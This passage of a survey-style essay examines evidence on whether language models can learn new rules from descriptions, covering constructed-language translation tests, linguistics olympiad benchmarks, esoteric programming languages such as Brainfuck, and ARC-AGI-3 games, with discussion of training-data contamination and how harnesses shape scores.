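In a third kind of test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qx" and "vj". When the prompt asked GPT-4o for a story in a language built from these pairs, a median of 57% of the letter pairs in its output came from the list. When a prompt with the same list asked for an English story, the share was 0.2%, so the model was not simply repeating whatever the prompt contained.

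### Had the models seen the rules before?

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training corpora, including OLMo 2's, for phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one distinctive phrase, a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, and it appeared at most four times in any corpus. Those matches came from a manual for embroidery software and a forum answer about email links.

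They also used the corpora as simple predictors. Given the start of a correct answer, they looked up which token most often followed the longest matching stretch of text. In 12 variants of the two translation tasks, the most frequent continuation was part of the right answer only once, and it never matched the answer's next three characters.

These searches make it very unlikely that a model had memorized the answers, but they are weaker evidence that it hadn't seen close equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues found with programming exercises that a search for exact phrases misses most semantic duplicates, and the training data probably contain many similar codes and translation puzzles. The searched corpora also don't include the private data of Qwen, the only model that solved the hardest task. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one rule weeks later, though the researchers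 think it very unlikely that their prompts had reached the tested models' training data.

### How far the argument goes

Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as an existence proof and explicitly do not claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding. To refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything, they need only some outputs that surface patterns can't explain. The exact translations into digits meet this standard, because it is hard to see how any tendency of tokens to occur together could produce 354075608095!- without some representation of the rules.

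The paper also makes the wider claim that the hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs", but the evidence for this is much thinner. Llama was the only base model, and it used the rare letter pairs about as often whether or not the prompt told it to. It beat random strings in the letter language, but copying the source sentence would too, because the correct translation reuses the name "Mary" and most of the verbs. Some of Llama's outputs were such copies. The letter prompt also includes one worked example of a word in the new language, so it isn't purely a test of stated rules. The remaining evidence is the verb task, where Llama marked only 68 verbs in 50 stories under the first prompt and 131 under the second.

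The results also don't show how widely any model can apply new rules. All fifty attempts were at the same translation, and a model that solves it might fail at another of the same difficulty. Succeeding about one time in ten is enough to prove that an ability exists, but it would be a poor score for a person with pencil and paper.

### A grammar that people learned too

Camlang, a constructed language from 2025, has been used to compare models with people directly. It combines grammatical features that each seem natural but do not occur together in any known language. It has a grammar book and a bilingual dictionary, and its test questions are translated from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

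GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in English and 47% in Camlang, and other reasoning models did worse. The English version is a control, showing that GPT-5 had the everyday knowledge it needed. The added steps of translation would lower anyone's score, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people who learned Camlang did considerably better than the models.

Even the 47% may overstate how much grammar GPT-5 had learned, because a solver who looks up the main words in a question can often guess the answer, as with the dog and the fish. The designers judged that GPT-5 showed some awareness of the grammar but nothing like people's systematic command of it. Reasoning models have improved so much since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 that the measured gap is probably out of date.

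### Olympiad puzzles in a new spelling

Linguistics olympiads give contestants a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and ask them to work out the rules and translate more. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes LingOly, a benchmark of 1,133 questions from 90 British olympiad puzzles, on topics from sound patterns to number systems. The puzzles are supposed to be self-contained, but a model may already know some of the language or have seen the puzzle and its solution.

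LingOly-TOO, a 2025 follow-up benchmark, blocks both routes by changing the spelling. For example, if every "k" in a puzzle becomes "t" and every "a" becomes "o", the words are no longer recognizable but the pattern that links them is intact. GPT-5, the best model the benchmark's developers tested, scored 48% overall and 31% on the hardest problems.

Accuracy dropped more from the original spelling to the new one for languages with more text available. The drop also appeared on puzzles from the 2025 British olympiad that were still unpublished at the time of the test. Leaked solutions can't explain that, so either the models were using knowledge of the languages themselves or the new spelling was harder to work with. The second explanation is difficult to dismiss because a model's tokens suit the usual spelling of a common language. Respelling breaks familiar words into fragments, whereas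 words in a rare language were already in fragments. But the gap narrowed when the prompt supplied the correct reasoning for a puzzle, which suggests that finding the rules was a larger problem than handling the new spelling.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a different check that doesn't change the spelling. It deletes single example sentences from a puzzle and records which questions can no longer be answered from the remaining evidence. A model that still answers such a question correctly must have guessed or used something outside the puzzle.

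The software around the model also affects its score. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx reports that giving GPT-5 Pro access to the web "pretty much solves" the tasks of the 2025 international olympiad. A score obtained with web access mostly reflects the ability to look things up.

### New rules, familiar ingredients

One can object that none of these languages is really new. The digit language has pronouns, possession and a past tense, and each of Camlang's features occurs in natural languages, even if the combination does not. A model trained on linguistics textbooks has already learned these categories. Only the symbols and the combination are new, so on this view a model that succeeds is recombining what it learned in training.

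The objection is correct, but it also applies to people. An adult who learns a language from a grammar book already knows what a past tense is, and nobody concludes that the adult has only recalled the new language. Knowing the categories also doesn't explain how a model combines them, since GPT-4o knew every category in the digit language and still failed. But the objection does mean that these results aren't evidence that a model can form a grammatical category it has never encountered.

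Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, measured how much familiar vocabulary helps models translate. They tested 12 models on translation to and from 21 existing invented languages. In the main test, the models got no description of the language. Some of these languages borrow their words from natural ones. In Interlingua, for example, "All human beings are born free" is "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", which anyone who knows some Spanish or Italian can guess. In Kotava, whose creator made up the words from scratch, the corresponding sentence begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf".

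When translating into English, the ten open-weight models averaged a chrF++ score of 35.2 for languages with borrowed words and 14.5 for those with made-up words. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Jeong and colleagues also estimated how much of each language was in OLMo 2's pretraining data. More exposure was associated with higher scores for the languages with borrowed words, but not for those with made-up words.

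They then added dictionary entries for each sentence's words to the prompt. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score by 9.8 points for languages with made-up words and by 5.1 for those with borrowed ones. As with Kalamang, much of what the models lacked was vocabulary. The dictionary helped less with borrowed words, evidently because the models had already been using natural languages to guess their meanings.

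Larger commercial models generally did better in the comparison, which included GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. This is weak evidence of learning from a description, since all 21 languages have texts online that the models may have trained on. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher when writing Toki Pona than when translating it into English (52.1 against 34.5), while for most of the other languages, translating into English was easier. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, each with many possible meanings, so this result suggests a limit that has little to do with how much of the language a model has seen.

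Grammar based on unfamiliar concepts is harder to test. Zimmerman and colleagues have written a rule under which speakers must alternate between object-subject-verb and verb-subject-object order from one clause to the next, but they have not yet published the results. Even that rule relies on the concepts of subject, object and verb. Any rule stated in English has to use concepts that English can express, so a written description can be used to test a model on new combinations of concepts, but it always supplies the concepts themselves. To test a model without supplying them, experimenters would have to let it work out the rules from what it observes.

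## Programming languages with little training data

Programming languages let a model try out new rules and see what happens, because a computer can run the model's code. Models have trained on enormous amounts of Python and JavaScript, but on very little code in the "esoteric" languages that hobbyists have invented and hardly anyone uses. A model with a general ability to program should be able to solve a simple problem in one of these languages after reading a description of the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), published in March 2026 and revised in May, tested this.

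### Eighty problems in seven languages

The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output for six test inputs. The benchmark uses the same problems for two familiar languages, Python and JavaScript, and five unfamiliar esoteric languages.

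| Language | How it works | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary language | 684,596 |
| JavaScript | Ordinary language | 648,084 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and execution can turn in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to functions | 25 |
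| Shakespeare | Programs are plays, and the dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 |

The counts cover only GitHub repositories that their owners tagged with the language's name, so the true totals are higher. By this measure, Python is about 340 times as common as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as common as Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra add that developers have no commercial reason to include these languages in post-training.

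Here is a complete program in Brainfuck:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

Each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at zero. The program begins at the first cell and runs from left to right.

| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| `,` | Read one character and store its numeric code in the first cell |
| `>` | Move to the second cell |
| `,` | Read another character |
| `[<+>-]` | Until the second cell is zero, add 1 to the first cell and subtract 1 from the second |
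| `<` | Move back to the first cell |
| `.` | Print the character whose code is in that cell |

One model's first answer to the problem of adding two integers was this program. For the input "5 7", it adds the character codes of "5" (53) and the space (32), then prints character 85, which is "U". A correct program takes one line in Python, but in this language it has to skip the space, handle minus signs and numbers with several digits, and print the sum in decimal. It also has to spread numbers over several cells, because one test is 999 + 1 and neither 999 nor 1,000 fits in a single cell.

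Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and asked for a program, without letting them run any code. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in both Python and JavaScript, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 98.8%. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 6.2% at the first attempt, and all the solved problems were from the easiest level. The best result under any conditions was 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, when it had up to five rounds to revise each program after seeing the test results.

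Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra give the average gain as 0.8 points, but the scores they list imply only 0.25, with 31 problems solved instead of 26 in 2,000 attempts. They write in the main text that the examples reveal no solutions to test problems, but the examples they list in an appendix are all test problems. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three of the 80 problems by copying from its prompt, yet in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language, the model solved fewer than three. That would mean either the examples didn't reach the models intact or the models didn't use them, so the small gain is poor evidence of how well models can learn a language from examples.

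The zero scores in Whitespace don't show whether the models could program in the language, because the models failed at least partly on format. They kept including visible characters, such as the marks that usually open a block of code, and the benchmark's interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected any answer that contained one. Sharma and Chopra, however, describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters. The answers might have failed even if the interpreter had ignored these characters, since the spaces between stray words would still have counted as commands.

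One of the researchers solved most of the problems using the same documentation, which suggests that the documentation was sufficient. However, the researcher could run programs while writing them, while the models could do so only in the few rounds of revision.

### The same problems with an interpreter

In June 2026, the reported gap nearly disappeared for the best model. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six agents, which are models that can edit files, run commands and respond to the results. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times on inputs it made up. It had three submissions per problem, and each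 returned only the number of hidden tests the program had passed. The revision rounds in the earlier study gave more feedback, showing the model the test inputs and the expected outputs.

The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved in its first session. For scores near the middle of the range, the 95% interval extends about 10 points each way.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
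|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Two of these models were also in the earlier study. GPT-5.4's best scores there average 5.0% over the same four languages, so it gained about 95 percentage points without any change to its weights. Kimi K2.5 rose from 0.9% to 11.3%. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls a model's input and tools. Harnesses have also had large effects on scores in games without instructions. The new harness let the agents run code, write much more text per problem and reuse earlier work, so the gain can't be attributed to the interpreter alone.

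Scores in familiar languages did not predict these results. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 score 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and 84.1% and 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. In the esoteric languages, their scores were 88 points apart. The agents used different harnesses, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Sharma and colleagues got similar results when they reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Kimi K2.5's harness.

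### Programs that write programs

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the prompt did not suggest it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, first tried to add two integers with 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck it wrote directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

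A very small generator, much simpler than the ones the agents built, shows how the method works:

```python
def move(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def add(a, b):
    return "[" + move(a, b) + "+" + move(b, a) + "-]"
```

The function `move` writes the arrows needed to get from one cell to another, and `add` writes a loop that empties cell a into cell b. If the cells are numbered from zero, `add(1, 0)` produces `[<+>-]`, the loop in the short program above. `add(9, 2)` produces the same loop with seven arrows in each direction. Anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to count those arrows, and recount them after moving anything to a different cell. With a generator, the agent can refer to cells by name, and the Python code counts the arrows.

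The agent can then build larger functions from smaller ones. Functions that copy a cell, test a condition and carry a digit combine into one that adds decimal numbers, and another function prints the result. The agent runs the generated program on its own test inputs. If the output is wrong, it corrects the Python function and generates the whole program again, instead of patching thousands of symbols. Later problems take less work because they need many of the same functions. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used.

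Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by requiring the two strongest agents to write the target language directly. They also tried generators in other languages. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
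| No generator | 27 | 29 |

The ban also caused large drops in performance in Befunge-98. It made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, the agents were already solving those problems without generators.

Another experiment tested whether weaker agents could adopt the method. Some got written advice to build a generator, test its parts and regenerate the code after each correction. Others also got a small library of helper code based on the strong agents' work. The library had functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and a Befunge-98 simulator, but no solutions to the test problems. The table again gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

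| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini struggled mainly with building the code to carry out an idea, rather than with finding the idea. That seems right, though the helper library also supplied a good part of the solution. Adding two integers in Brainfuck is hard because of the decimal arithmetic, which the library already contained. Haiku 4.5 could not use even this code. It also stayed near zero as the researchers raised the limit on interpreter runs from three per problem to no limit at all, while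 Opus 4.6 solved more problems.

### Adaptation or translation

Sharma and colleagues read these results as showing that the best agents learned to use an unfamiliar language within a session. A more skeptical reading is that the agents avoided the unfamiliar part by translating the problem back into Python, the language they are best at.

The Brainfuck results give the skeptic considerable support. Without a generator written in a familiar language, GPT-5.4 failed 50 of the 79 problems it had previously solved. Hobbyists have also published compilers that turn ordinary code into Brainfuck, and the training data probably include some of them, so the agents may have known about this method as well as the language.

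But the agent still has to learn the target language to translate into it. A Python function that generates Brainfuck only works if its output follows Brainfuck's rules, so the agent has to get those rules right to write the function. The skeptical reading also doesn't explain all the results. Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most five in the earlier study. In Shakespeare, the rarest of the languages, it solved all 80 problems, apparently with little help from generators.

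The agents' work is most reasonably described as recombination. Their knowledge of algorithms and Python came from training, and at least some of their knowledge of the esoteric languages probably did too. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data and explicitly don't claim that the languages were absent from it. The agents had to work out how to fit these parts together for each problem, and the weaker agents' failures show that this was far from automatic. This is substantial generalization, but it isn't clear evidence that a model can learn a programming language it has never encountered.

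The June results also showed that GPT-5.4's drop from 100% to 11.2% came mostly from the difficulty of writing long, fragile programs with little or no chance to run them. Few human programmers could write 24,500 bytes of working Brainfuck under those conditions. Sharma and Chopra had described the drop as a collapse of reasoning outside the training distribution.

### Rare languages or hard ones

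The low scores in the original comparison could come from a lack of training data, from the difficulty of the languages, or from both. The languages are rare, but their inventors also made them hard to use on purpose. A fair test of familiarity needs tasks of equal difficulty, and writing one line of Python is not as hard as writing thousands of Brainfuck symbols.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce leading models to single-digit scores. They point out that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new mathematical results, and that models do well in less common but ordinary languages such as Rust. They also cite an experiment in which models' accuracy at recognizing a type of mathematical function fell gradually as the functions became more complicated. In the esoteric languages, by contrast, accuracy dropped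 to zero above the easiest level.

This reply mostly answers a different objection. Success at the olympiad shows that models can solve hard problems, but they already solve these 80 problems in Python, so nobody disputes that they can. The question is whether writing the solutions in Brainfuck would be hard even for a model trained on plenty of Brainfuck. The comparison with Rust doesn't settle this, because Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and much easier to use.

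The scores also suggest that rarity isn't the main cause. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the esoteric languages, with 2,028 repositories, but the six agents averaged only 35% in it. They averaged 48% in Shakespeare, which has 11 repositories, and 84% in Whitespace, which has 125. Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the Brainfuck problems and 70% of the Shakespeare ones. Within this group, a language's difficulty seems to matter more than its rarity, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern, and repository counts are a crude measure of training data.

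Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they can't prove the cause without a controlled experiment. They suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training. If two copies of a model differed only in that exposure, the language would be equally difficult for both, so any difference in their scores would come from exposure. The opposite approach is to remove an easy language from the training data. Researchers have done this by asking a model trained only on text from before 1931 to write Python.

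### Rare languages with practical uses

Testing models on languages designed for real work but with little public code is another way to separate rarity from deliberate oddity. *CangjieBench* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Cangjie, a recent general-purpose language. The team translated 248 tasks by hand from two public Python benchmarks, so that the kinds of task would be familiar but their Cangjie solutions would not be online.

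Idris is another practical language with little public code. ITPro reports that the researcher Minda Li raised GPT-5's success rate in Idris from 39% to 96% by telling the model when its program was wrong and letting it try again. As with the esoteric languages, the first attempt greatly understated what the model could do with feedback. GPT-5 had already learned enough Idris to solve 39% of the tasks without feedback, and each error message gave it information that its training may have lacked. The scores therefore support a narrower conclusion than that of Li's colleague Bhaskar Krishnamachari, who said that AI tools can now "transcend their initial training".

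Companies have a commercial interest in these languages. COBOL runs more than 40% of online banking systems, and weather forecasters use Fortran. Customers had told OpenAI that coding models often struggled with such languages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* presented results on COBOL, Fortran, Visual Basic and others, which all have much less code and documentation for models to learn from than Python does.

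OpenAI built two benchmarks. In MultiLangBench, a model must write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and each engine must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used database program. In the other benchmark, a model must translate an existing COBOL program into another language without changing what the program does. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests in MultiLangBench, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026).

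A database engine is a far larger program than anything in EsoLang-Bench, so the result is evidence against the claim that models can write substantial software only in the most popular languages. It isn't directly comparable with the esoteric scores, though, because MultiLangBench's figure is the share of tests passed, while a program in EsoLang-Bench had to pass every test to get any credit. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than GPT-5.4. And an average over 20 languages doesn't show how much worse the model does in COBOL, for example, than in a language with plenty of training data.

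The result also doesn't show that the ability came from general programming skill rather than from training on these languages. Decades of COBOL and Fortran manuals exist, and SQLite's source code is public, so a model could translate a familiar design. OpenAI also set out to improve its models in these languages. Sharma and Chopra could argue that nobody would bother to train a model on Befunge-98, but that argument doesn't apply to languages used in banking software. Such training doesn't require much existing code, because reinforcement learning can use the model's own attempts.

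## Games that come without instructions

A written description of a language supplies the concepts a model needs to use it. A game without instructions supplies much less. The player has to press keys, watch what changes, and work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, created 135 such games for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it launched in March 2026. No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch, but by November the best score was 100%. The models may have become better at learning new rules on the spot, but the software around them also changed, and their developers may have trained them on similar games.

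### Two earlier sets of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of static puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

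The harder rules held models back for about a year. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on its successor, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Official scores come from hidden puzzles, so a model can't simply have memorized the answers. But the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, and ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles that they hardly needed to adapt. As evidence, it cites reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colors, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the color code that ARC puzzles use.

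This shows that the model knew the format, which is unsurprising for puzzles that have been public since 2019, but not how much that knowledge helped. Competition entries are better evidence of what practice can do. An NVIDIA team won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only four billion weights that they trained on computer-generated puzzles and then trained further during the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Such a small model is very unlikely to have broad abilities, so a good ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't require them.

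### A game about a bucket of paint

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

One public game, code-named cd82, shows a container, some paint and a small target picture in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what these keys do, realize that the aim is to copy the target, and turn the container the right way before each dip. The game has six levels. As in all the games, the first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned.

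The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They considered two of their own games too alike if they could find a single program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This roughly measures the distance between tasks, but it compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

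ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private ones for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

To select the games, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's (2026) statement that "Humans score 100%" therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

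### Scoring by the number of actions

In keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, the score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on how far it gets. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions gets

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, counting unfinished levels as zero. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. The total score is the average of the scores for all games. Here is an invented example with five levels.

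| Level and weight | Baseline actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 26.9% for the game, even though it finished four of the five levels. If it had finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions, it would have scored only 25%. A middling score can therefore mean that a model finished levels slowly, as well as that it failed to finish them.

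Scores below 1% mean failure. A model that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, at the baseline pace, gets 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%. If it did that in four of 55 such games and finished no levels in the others, it would average 0.5%.

Ordinary people would not score 100% either, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

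### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games in 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Date | Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
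| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| March 25 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | – |
| March 25 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | – |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.46 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.72 |
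| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.00 |

The Standard scores from October and November come from Faisal's article. ARC Prize's results list does not include the harness used for its Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores. Fable also has a lower Standard score, which implies that it used the adapter for its higher score, and Carbon very probably used the adapter too.

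ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the spring models did so badly. Coding models compared the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. Most often, a model identified what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to copy the target, and it scored zero.

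Both models also kept mistaking the games for well-known ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the ball-and-paddle game Breakout, and wasted moves testing that idea. The training data seem to have done harm in these cases by suggesting familiar games that looked similar but had different rules. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct because its official runs returned no reasoning. ARC Prize instead prompted the model to explain its reasoning in separate runs, which may have changed how it played.

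Models sometimes finished a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while playing as if a click teleported its character. That assumption was good enough for the first level, but the next one required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model got stuck because it kept the assumption. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) similarly argues, about a small open model, that success on one level can fit several explanations, only some of which work on the next.

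### Memory between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the official harness, which it says discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

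OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

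The comparison used the same model and the same games, so it is good evidence that memory had held the model back. However, OpenAI had an interest in the result, and ARC Prize does not accept public-game scores as a measure of progress. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. The dispute was partly about whether that setup used an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's models already had.

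ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. These are some of the results it published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because turning off the hidden reasoning led the model to do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

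Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which the adapter can't explain. Better memory wasn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% with the same two features on easier games. The newer model must have been much better at playing, and the adapter let it use that ability fully.

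ARC Prize now reports both scores. It says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where a model must decide what to write down. That is reasonable to test, but the adapter comes closer to the conditions for human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter doesn't give the model a code interpreter or any advice about the games.

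Other harnesses give much more help. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a model writes a simulator of each game in Python and makes a prediction before each batch of actions. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, and even GPT-5.5 scored 50.2%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a similar method with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Opus first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Fable, and kept the better result. This selection alone raises the score somewhat.

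These scores show that the models could do far more than their official results in spring and early summer suggested, but the harness designers could study the games beforehand. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another harness of this kind and acknowledges that only the private games can show whether its tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

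In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that performance with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the original three, so the harness worked on one new game and failed on another.

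Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first mid-2026 prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that handmade tools made the model play worse.

### Rules in shorthand

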